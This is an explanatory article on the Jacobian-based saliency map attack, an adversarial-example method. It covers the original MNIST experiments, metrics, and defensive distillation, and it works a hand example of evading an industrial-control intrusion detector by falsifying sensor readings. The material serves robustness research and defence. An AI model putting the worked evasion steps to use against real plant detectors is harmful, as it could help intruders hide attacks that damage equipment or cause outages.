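# The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and its use against classifiers in industrial control systems

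## Machine-learning detectors in industrial plants and how they can be deceived

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes a machine-learning classifier err by changing only a few input values, chosen because the classifier's output is most sensitive to them. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published the attack in 2015 and demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits. Researchers have since used it to test classifiers that monitor power grids and water plants for intrusions and equipment faults. A missed intrusion there can lead to damaged machinery or a blackout, so it matters whether an attacker can evade the detector by altering a few readings.

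### From a water tank to a table of numbers

An industrial control system consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process. In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the reading with a target, say 0.80 metres, and when the level is too low it sends a command to an actuator, here the motor that opens the inlet valve. An operator follows the level on a screen and can change the target there. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop for plants of every kind. "Operational technology" is a wider term that also covers building automation and transport systems.

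A logging program can turn the state of the tank into one row of a table every second:

| Time | Level (m) | Inflow (l/s) | Valve open | Commands received | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | 0.79 | 4.1 | 1 | 1 | normal |
| 10:00:02 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | normal |
| 10:00:03 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 1 | 6 | attack |

In the third row, the valve's reported status is open, yet no water flows, and six commands have arrived within a second. Every column except the time and the label is a feature. Network messages appear as counts, lengths or flags, such as the command count here. Real tables have many more columns. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) uses power-grid data with 128 columns, of which 116 are electrical measurements and 12 come from logs and security alerts. Researchers often rescale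 every column to run from 0 to 1, so that a change of 0.1 means a tenth of that column's range.

Falsified readings are a long-standing concern in industrial plants. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes intruders sending operators inaccurate information to hide unauthorised changes. In a plant that uses a machine-learning detector, an intruder has to deceive the detector as well as the operators.

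Such models can run at several levels of a plant, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that look for local anomalies. Higher up, models search data from the supervisory system for early signs of equipment trouble, or estimate from stored records when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models typically stay in the business network. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports the US National Security Agency's finding that organisations increasingly build AI into operational technology, which adds new points of attack. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*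 (2026), which opened a revision of the 2023 guide, proposed new or expanded guidance on anomaly detection, AI and machine learning.

### Trees, forests and neural networks

An intrusion detection system is software that labels traffic or measurements as normal or as signs of an attack. A supervised system learns from correctly labeled examples. A fault classifier works the same way but uses other labels, such as the type of short circuit or the part that has failed.

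The decision tree is the simplest of these models to picture. It is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether more than three commands arrived in the last second and, if so, whether the inflow is below 0.5 litres per second. Each path ends in a label, and training finds the questions and thresholds that best separate the labelled rows. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees. The one in *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (2026) has 100 trees, each grown on its own random resample of the training rows.

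A neural network passes the row through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, written *z*. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If the logit for "attack" is 2.0 and the logit for "normal" is 0.5, softmax gives 0.82 and 0.18, and the detector raises an alarm. Every step of this calculation has a slope, except at isolated kinks, so anyone with a copy of the network can compute how much the probability of "attack" would change if the level reading rose slightly, and do the same for every other column. The slopes for all the columns form the gradient, which JSMA requires.

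A decision tree has no useful gradient for JSMA to follow, because its output changes only in steps. Suppose a tree tests whether the water level exceeds 0.85 metres. Raising the reading from 0.80 to 0.81 changes nothing, and the result of the test flips only when the reading passes 0.85. Between steps, the slope of the output is zero with respect to every input. Averaging 100 trees makes the steps finer, but the output is still flat between them.

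This matters because trees are common in the field. Of the 23 earlier industrial detection studies that Anthi and colleagues tabulated, 15 used a decision tree or a random forest and only six used a neural network. That count dates from 2020 and covers research prototypes, not installed products, but later work on network traffic gives a reason to expect trees to remain common. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), tree ensembles beat the best deep network on every dataset, though only by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of F1, a score explained below. Traffic features are heavily skewed, but skew does not hurt a tree, because its thresholds depend only on the order of the values in a column, and stretching or squeezing the column preserves that order. Neural networks' results on tables often depend heavily on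 how the engineer prepares the features and trains the model, according to *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026), for reasons that nobody fully understands.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The standard vocabulary for attacks on such models comes from a NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts false or mislabelled rows into the detector's training data. Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker changes the input but not the model, so that the detector labels a row recorded during a real attack as "normal". An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and JSMA is a method for making them.

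In an evasion attack, the attacker can aim for one particular wrong class or for any wrong class. These aims are the same when a detector has only two labels, but they differ for a fault classifier with a dozen labels, because sending a repair crew to the wrong line causes a different harm from sending no crew.

An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, except perhaps the answers it returns to queries. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, and papers define them differently. Anthi and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the full dataset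 and its features but not the target model. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who knows the model's basic architecture but not its weights. These two attackers would need to steal different things from a plant, so a reader can learn very little from the term alone about how hard an attack would be.

An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate on similar data, run a white-box attack against it, and feed the resulting adversarial examples to the real detector. Examples that also fool the detector are said to transfer. Transfer makes gradient-based attacks on decision trees possible because the surrogate is a neural network, which has gradients. The attacker hopes that the tree's boundary between "normal" and "attack" lies in roughly the same place as the surrogate's, which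 is sometimes the case. Vassilev and colleagues report that different models often learn intersecting boundaries, and that success depends mainly on the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A failed transfer therefore does not show whether the detector is robust or the surrogate was a poor match.

CISA tells plant operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in the threats they plan for, but evidence of either in a working plant is harder to find. The real-world evasion cases in the NIST taxonomy come from face recognition, phishing pages and malware detection. In the phishing case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector was unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. Experiments with JSMA therefore measure a weakness that intruders could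 exploit, but do not show what intruders actually do.

### How large is a change?

To compare attacks one needs a measure of how far the altered row lies from the original. Three are in common use. L0 is the number of columns that changed, however much each one moved. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares and take the root. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change in any single column. Two invented changes to a row of 100 rescaled columns show how far these can disagree:

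| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column by 0.4 and another by 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every column by 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A perturbation that changes a few features by a large amount can have the same L2 size as one that changes many features slightly. The first is much smaller when measured by L0, which counts the changed features. The second is much smaller when measured by L∞, which is the largest change to any single feature. JSMA aims for a small L0, which makes it a sparse attack.

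The usual contrast is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced, and which changes all the columns in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Here x is the original row, y its correct label and w the weights of the network. J is the loss, which training is meant to reduce and which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each column. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, and moves every column with a nonzero slope by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The L∞ size of the change is therefore ε.

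Pauling and colleagues use a plain weighted sum to retrace the original argument for why such small nudges can work. If there are n columns and the weights have an average magnitude of m, then moving every column by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of columns even though the change in each one stays small. With 100 columns, an average weight of 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the sum moves by 2.0. If that sum is the "attack" logit from the softmax example, it drops from 2.0 to 0, below the 0.5 for "normal", and the detector no longer raises an alarm.

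A sparse attack reaches the same 2.0 by changing fewer columns. If two columns have weights of 3.5 and 2, changing the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.3 is enough (1.4 + 0.6). In a plant, FGSM would require the intruder to falsify every sensor and log entry at once, and it would change the valve column from 1 to 0.95, a value no open-or-shut valve reports. Anthi and colleagues call JSMA the more realistic attack because it alters a small share of the features at a time. That is a fair reason, but L0 measures only how many columns change, not whether the intruder can reach them or whether the new values are physically possible.

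### Counting the errors

Whether an attack has worked depends on which errors one counts. Suppose a detector sees 1,000 rows, of which 950 are normal and 50 come from real attacks. A confusion matrix sorts its answers:

| | Detector answers "normal" | Detector answers "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Really normal | 931 | 19 |
| Really an attack | 10 | 40 |

The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the detector labels as normal, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal rows that it labels as attacks, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all rows that it labels correctly, here 97.1%.

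Many of the studies report an F1 score instead. For the attack class, precision is the share of alarms that are real (40 of 59, or 0.68) and recall is the share of attacks caught (40 of 50, or 0.80). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. The same formula gives 0.98 for the normal class. Weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to class size. Because 95% of the rows are normal, the lower attack score has little effect on the average, which is 0.97.

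Now let an intruder alter the attack rows so that the detector catches only 10 of the 50, and set beside it a "detector" that never raises an alarm:

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evasion attack | 20% | 2% | 97.1% | 0.97 |
| After the evasion attack | 80% | 2% | 94.1% | 0.93 |
| No alarm, ever | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0.93 |

The miss rate has quadrupled, while weighted F1 has fallen by only 0.04. The detector that catches nothing has a higher accuracy than the one under attack. Reporting only accuracy or weighted F1 can therefore hide a successful evasion almost completely. Attacks can also outnumber normal rows. In the power-grid data of Anthi and colleagues, about 71% of the rows are attacks, so a baseline that always predicts the most common class raises an alarm on every row. It misses no attacks but still gets a weighted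 F1 of only 0.58.

CISA warns that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators into further mistakes, and it asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Attacks are far rarer in practice than in most research datasets, so even a 2% false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. If 10 rows in 100,000 came from an attack, the detector above would raise about 2,000 false alarms and 8 true ones.

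## The original attack on handwritten digits, step by step

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA and used it to attack a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The algorithm therefore treats an image as a row of data like those from the water tank, but with 784 columns instead of a handful.

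### From a minimisation problem to a table of slopes

The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network F produce a chosen output y*:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) = y*

The bars stand for any measure of size that suits the input. JSMA uses the L0 measure, which counts the features that change. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a network of realistic size. The network is non-linear, so no formula gives the answer, and there are roughly 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 32 pixels out of 784, too many to try. Papernot and colleagues settled for a step-by-step search guided by the network's derivatives.

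"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" uses a toy network to show why it helps to know the slope of the output with respect to each input. The network has two inputs and computes a logical AND, so its output should be near 1 only when both inputs round to 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input is close to 0, the output hardly changes. An attacker can therefore use the slopes to choose which inputs to change.

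The forward derivative, or Jacobian, is the table of all these slopes. It has one entry, ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, for every combination of a class j and a feature i, which makes 7,840 entries for ten digits and 784 pixels. The chain rule fills the table layer by layer, starting from the input. Suppose a unit receives the outputs g₁ … gₘ of the previous layer, forms the weighted sum s = w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ + b, and passes it through a non-linear function f. The slope of its output h with respect to feature i is

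∂h/∂xᵢ = f′(s) × (w₁ ∂g₁/∂xᵢ + … + wₘ ∂gₘ/∂xᵢ)

A unit's slope is the weighted sum of the slopes from the layer before, using the unit's weights, multiplied by the slope of f at the unit's current sum.

A small invented network with two inputs and two hidden units illustrates the arithmetic. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 3, and at the current input their functions f have slopes of 0.25 and 0.1. The hidden units' slopes with respect to the first input are therefore 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The output score is 4 times the first hidden unit minus 5 times the second, so its slope with respect to the first input is 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The same steps for the second input give −2.5. A small increase in the first input therefore raises the score, while the same increase in the second lowers it by a larger amount.

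JSMA needs the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Training involves similar calculations, but uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can compute the slopes JSMA needs from the architecture and weights, without the training data, so the attack requires slightly less than full white-box knowledge. The units must have differentiable functions, and the network must contain no loops. Papernot and colleagues did not treat recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in.

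### Which features to raise and which to lower

The slopes alone do not say which feature to change, because each feature has ten of them. The adversarial saliency map condenses them into one score per feature. For a target class t, let

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the slope of the target class, and
βᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all the other classes j.

The map for raising features is then

S(x, t)[i] = αᵢ × |βᵢ| if αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

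Each condition excludes changes that may not help the attack. If αᵢ is negative, raising the feature makes the target class less likely. If βᵢ is positive, raising it strengthens the other classes as a group, and one of them may stay ahead of the target even though the target's score has gone up. The multiplication favours features that both strengthen the target and weaken the other classes. A feature with α = 3 and β = −3 scores 9, while one with α = 5 and β = −1 scores only 5, although both widen the gap between the target and the rest by the same amount.

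A feature may also be more useful to the attacker when it goes down. The second map handles this by reversing the signs:

S(x, t)[i] = |αᵢ| × βᵢ if αᵢ ≤ 0 and βᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here a negative α helps the attacker, since lowering the feature then raises the target's score. The attacker chooses one of the two maps before starting. Papernot and colleagues never mixed them within a run, so each run either only brightened pixels or only darkened them.

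### Why the attack searches for pairs

In practice, very few single pixels pass both conditions. The version that Papernot and colleagues ran therefore adds up the slopes of two pixels and applies the conditions to the sums. Their own example shows how this helps:

| | α (target) | β (other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because β is positive |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because α is negative |
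| p and q together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Changing pixel p raises the target class's output a lot, but p fails on its own only because it also slightly raises the outputs of the other classes. Pixel q greatly lowers the other classes' outputs, but it slightly lowers the target's too. Changing both pixels together raises the target's output and lowers the others.

Searching for pairs takes longer than searching for single pixels. With 784 pixels, there are 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs to score in the first round. Groups of three might compensate for each other even better, but there are about 80 million of them. For an input with 128 columns, the size of the power-grid data used by Anthi and colleagues, the search covers only 8,128 pairs and takes almost no time. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, however, has about 36 billion pairs of values. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still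 cites this quadratic growth as the main reason why researchers rarely use the attack on large images.

### The loop and its three stopping rules

The attack repeats the same few operations:

1. Compute the forward derivative for the image as it now stands.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and take the best one.
3. Change both pixels by the step size θ.
4. Remove a pixel from the search if it has reached 0 or 1.
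5. Run the network on the altered image.

The loop ends when the network gives the target label, the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no pixels remain in the search. Only the first outcome counts as a success. The published pseudocode has no rule for a round in which no pixel pair meets the conditions, which matters for one of the detectors below.

Papernot and colleagues define θ as the change made to each selected feature in one round, and it can be positive or negative. They express the feature budget Υ, which many later papers write as γ, as a percentage of all pixels. Since every round changes two pixels, the budget fixes the number of rounds:

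maximum rounds = ⌊784 × Υ / (2 × 100)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For Υ = 14.5% the result is 56 rounds, or 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of the image.

This formula gives the number of rounds, which determines the number of changed pixels only if each pixel changes once. With θ = +1 this holds, because one step takes any pixel to its maximum and removes it from the search. With θ = 0.2 a black pixel needs five steps to become white, so the loop may pick it repeatedly, and 56 rounds may change far fewer than 112 pixels. Two studies that report the same budget but use different step sizes therefore set different limits on the attacker.

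The search is greedy because it takes the highest-scoring pair of pixels at each step and never undoes a choice. It can miss a smaller set of pixels that would have worked, so the number of pixels JSMA changes is an upper bound on the number an attacker needs.

### Logits in place of probabilities

The formulas above use F, the network's output probabilities, but in the experiments Papernot and colleagues computed the slopes of the logits, the ten values of the last layer before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the original attack the same way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

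The reason is the shape of the softmax. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives its slope for a class with probability p as p(1 − p), a standard derivative. The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so when a network assigns one class a probability close to 1, its probabilities are almost flat, however strongly its logits respond to the input. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) at the original image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the nearest adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues report better results with the logits.

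Using logits also makes both conditions necessary. Probabilities always add up to 1, so when the target's probability rises, the others must fall by the same total. Logits have no fixed sum, so raising a pixel can increase the target's logit and the other logits as well. The condition on β rules out such pixels.

It does not screen out all of them. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, point out that a pixel can satisfy both conditions on the logits while the target's probability goes down. The derivative they use is

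∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − (sum over the other classes k of Fₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

so each rival class counts in proportion to its current probability. JSMA counts them all equally. Suppose that a network with three classes gives a "4" a probability of 0.89, a "9" 0.10 and a "1" 0.01, and that the attacker wants a "9". Raising some pixel changes the three logits at rates of +2, +1 and −5. Then α = 1 and β = 2 − 5 = −3, and the pixel passes with a score of 3. But the formula gives 0.9 × 1 − (0.89 × 2 − 0.01 × 5) = −0.83. The pixel has suppressed a "1" that was never in contention and strengthened the "4" that the attacker needed to beat.

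### 270,000 attempts on MNIST

The target was a version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 500 units and a softmax over ten classes. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

Papernot and colleagues first took ten images, one of each digit, and tried to turn each into the nine other digits by brightening pixels (θ = +1), with no limit on how many they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, using between 2 and 108 pixels. All 90 also succeeded when the attack darkened pixels instead (θ = −1). When they ran the brightening attack on a blank image, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits, so for these classes at least, the map had identified pixels that belong to the digit's shape.

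The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. The attack tried to make the classifier read each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts, all with θ = +1 and a budget of 14.5%.

| Source of the images | Attempts that reached the target class | Pixels changed in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% |
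| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% |
| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% |

Overall, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Each took less than a second. It made no difference whether the network had seen the image during training.

These numbers are strong evidence that an attacker who has the network's weights can get almost any wrong digit out of it. The average of 4.02% excludes roughly 7,800 failed attempts; including them raises it to 4.44%. Papernot and colleagues chose the 14.5% budget after seeing that larger budgets barely improved the success rate, so the reported rate is for an attacker who can change about as many pixels as are useful. An intruder who can change only 2% of the features would succeed less often.

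Darkening pixels worked much less well. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, with an average of 3.62% of pixels changed in the successes. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information, making it harder for the network to classify the image as anything. The attack may also have failed more often because most of an MNIST image is background already at 0, which leaves few pixels to darken. The perfect score on ten images, with no budget, did not predict the result on thousands. Neither figure shows whether raising or lowering values would work better on a table of sensor readings, which may sit anywhere in their range.

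Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, had a modest effect in a preliminary test. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial images to the training set and attacked the new network 9,000 times. They report that the attack still worked most of the time, but its success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of pixels changed rose by 37.5%.

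### Could people still read the digits?

An adversarial image is supposed to fool the network but not a person. To test whether people were fooled, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each participant three images and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The three groups described in the paper add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

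| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered with θ = +1, below 14.29% of pixels | 95% | 90% |
| Altered with θ = +1, above 14.29% of pixels | not given | 71% |

Another group saw 5,355 images altered with different step sizes (θ). Their answers were about as accurate as for unaltered images when θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, but accuracy fell to about 90% at −1 and +1.

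People could therefore still read most of the altered digits. The paper also concludes that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study could not establish this because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked tampered with. A digit can be legible even when the changes to it are plain to see. The 14.29% threshold may reflect the algorithm's setting more than any limit of human vision, because it equals 112 pixels, the most that the attack can change in 56 rounds.

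### Hardness and adversarial distance

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The hardest targets to reach were 1 and 7, which makes sense for an attack that can only add brightness, since it is difficult to turn an 8 into a 1 by adding strokes. For the difficult pairs, most of the extra pixel changes went into moving the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of pixel changes for every pair.

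To put one number on each pair of source class s and target class t, Papernot and colleagues defined its hardness as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε the average share of pixels changed at that rate. They ran the attack with nine budgets from 0.3% to 38.3% and computed the area under the resulting curve. A pair is hard if high success rates require many pixels.

Hardness is known only after thousands of attacks. A defender would prefer a warning in advance, and for that purpose they proposed the adversarial distance:

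A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score in the first saliency map) / (number of features)

The distance is 0.5 if half the features could help the attacker, and close to 1 if hardly any could. The distances for the class pairs, averaged over 1,000 images, formed a pattern that resembled the hardness values. Papernot and colleagues compared the two patterns visually, as shaded grids, which supports only a rough ranking of class pairs. They also suggested measuring a network's robustness by the smallest distance over all inputs and targets, but the formula counts features regardless of how steep their slopes are.

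### A four-feature detector worked by hand

An intrusion detector usually has two classes, not ten. The smallest useful example has four rescaled features and no hidden layer. Its weights are (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and its bias is 0.5. Suppose the features are the number of commands, the inflow, the water level and the motor current, and that the current row, recorded during an attack, is (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5). The logit for "attack" is

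z = 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

and the logit for "normal" is fixed at 0. Softmax turns these into an attack probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.75)) = 0.85, and the detector raises the alarm.

The intruder's target class is "normal". To start with the simplest version, let the attack use the map for raising single features, with θ = 0.2 and slopes taken from the probabilities. Each slope of the "normal" probability equals −0.85 × 0.15 times the feature's weight, or about −0.126 times the weight:

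| Feature | Weight | Slope of "normal" (α) | Slope of "attack" (β) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Commands | 3 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 Inflow | −4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 Level | 1 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 Motor current | −0.5 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.004 |

Feature 2 wins easily. Every step of 0.2 lowers the logit by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8:

| Step | Reported inflow | Logit | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|
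| Start | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.65 | 0.34 |

After three steps the detector labels the row "normal", and the intruder has falsified one reading. The best feature stays the same throughout because this detector has no hidden layer. In a deeper network the slopes change as the input changes, so JSMA recomputes them in every round.

The pair rule would lead to a different choice. Three of the six possible pairs pass the conditions: features 1 and 2 (score 0.02), features 2 and 3 (0.14), and features 2 and 4 (0.32). The last pair scores highest, so the attack raises the inflow and the motor current together. Each round lowers the logit by 0.9, and the attack probability falls from 0.85 to 0.70 and then to 0.49. This takes one round fewer, but the intruder has to falsify two readings, and the second contributes only a ninth of the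 effect.

### What changes when there are only two classes

The columns for α and β in the detector's table are mirror images. This is no accident. Write N for the probability of "normal" and A for that of "attack". Since N + A = 1, any rise in one is a fall in the other. The softmax derivatives lead to the same result. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and with respect to the other logit it is minus the product of the two probabilities. With two classes, 1 − N is simply A, so the chain rule gives

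∂N/∂xᵢ = N × A × (∂z(normal)/∂xᵢ − ∂z(attack)/∂xᵢ)

∂A/∂xᵢ = N × A × (∂z(attack)/∂xᵢ − ∂z(normal)/∂xᵢ)

and therefore βᵢ = −αᵢ. The two conditions of the saliency map become one, because α is positive exactly when β is negative. The score α × |β| becomes α². Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so the map does nothing except rank the features by their gradient.

The two conditions also collapse into one with ten classes if the attacker uses probabilities, because all ten slopes must then add up to zero. The pixels in Papernot and colleagues' example, with slopes of 5 and 0.1 or −0.5 and −6, could not exist in a map built on probabilities. There is also no longer a reason to search for pairs, since no feature can pass one condition and fail the other, and so none has a flaw that a partner could make up for. The best pair is always the two features with the largest slopes.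 If only one feature in the row helps the intruder, the pair rule still selects a second one that does nothing or pushes the wrong way.

For a normal-or-attack detector, then, JSMA on probabilities reduces to repeatedly finding the feature with the steepest slope towards "normal" and moving it. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used this method explicitly in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Their detector classifies Android apps as benign or malicious from a list of yes-or-no features. In each round, the attack finds the absent feature with the largest slope towards "benign" and adds it to the app, up to a limit of 20. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the malicious apps that the detector had caught evaded it after these changes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for testing such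 attacks, also defines its pair map on probabilities, so the simplification applies there too.

FGSM uses the same information as JSMA. When the true label is "attack", the gradient of the usual training loss is the gradient of N, divided by A, so both methods rank the four features in the same order and give them the same signs. If an experiment finds one method stronger than the other on a two-class detector, the difference comes from how each method distributes its changes across the features and how large the researchers allowed those changes to be.

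Logits behave less predictably. Softmax depends only on the difference between two logits, so adding the same amount to both leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains that two networks can therefore agree on all probabilities and still have very different logit gradients. The four-feature detector is an extreme case because its logit for "normal" is always 0. Every α is then 0, no feature gets a positive score, and a logit-based JSMA cannot start. If "attack" instead has the logit z/2 and "normal" has −z/2, the difference is still z, and every row keeps the same probability. But the slopes of "normal" are now −1.5, 2, −0.5 and 0.25, and the attack picks feature 2 as before.

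A detector can thus look immune to JSMA because of how its last layer is written. To interpret a failed attack on a two-class detector, a reader needs to know whether the software used logits or probabilities. With a dozen fault labels and logits, however, α and β carry separate information, so the full saliency map is useful.

The adversarial distance has the same simplification. Two of the four features have a positive score, so the distance is 0.5. A detector with weights a tenth as large, and the bias adjusted to keep the starting probability at 0.85, would also have a distance of 0.5, but no amount of raising the features within their range could change its classification.

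### Few changes are not small changes

For FGSM to silence the four-feature detector, ε must be about 0.21, because the weights' magnitudes add up to 8.5 and 1.75 / 8.5 is about 0.21. Set beside the other attacks, that gives:

| Attack | Features changed (L0) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Largest change (L∞) | Attack probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, θ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
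| Pairs, θ = 0.2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.21 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Single features, θ = +1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

JSMA changes the fewest features, but by the largest amounts. In the last row, one step raises the reported inflow from 0.2 to the top of its range.

The digit experiments used this last setting, with θ = +1, so every selected pixel becomes fully white whatever its original brightness. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) therefore describes the method as saturating a few pixels. The 4.02% in the headline result is the percentage of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

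Papernot and colleagues found that smaller steps required changing more pixels. They wanted to change as few as possible, so they kept θ at +1. For an intruder in a plant, the better choice depends on whether it is harder to gain control of one more sensor or to get an inflow reading at the top of its range past the operator.

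## Later tests, revised versions and software implementations

Researchers soon used JSMA to test defences. One of the first such tests came from the group that had invented the attack. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a training method called defensive distillation and reported that it stopped JSMA almost completely.

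### Defensive distillation

The method adds a constant to the softmax, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 5 and 1 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 20. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, then replaces the correct label of each training image with the probabilities that this network computes for it. A second network of the same design learns from these softer labels at the same temperature. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

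Papernot and colleagues took 100 digits from MNIST and 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, another standard collection with ten classes. They aimed each image at all nine wrong classes and let JSMA change at most 112 features:

| Training temperature | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
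| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation makes a network smoother, so that its output reacts less to small changes in the input. They reported that the average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs, compared with 8 before distillation.

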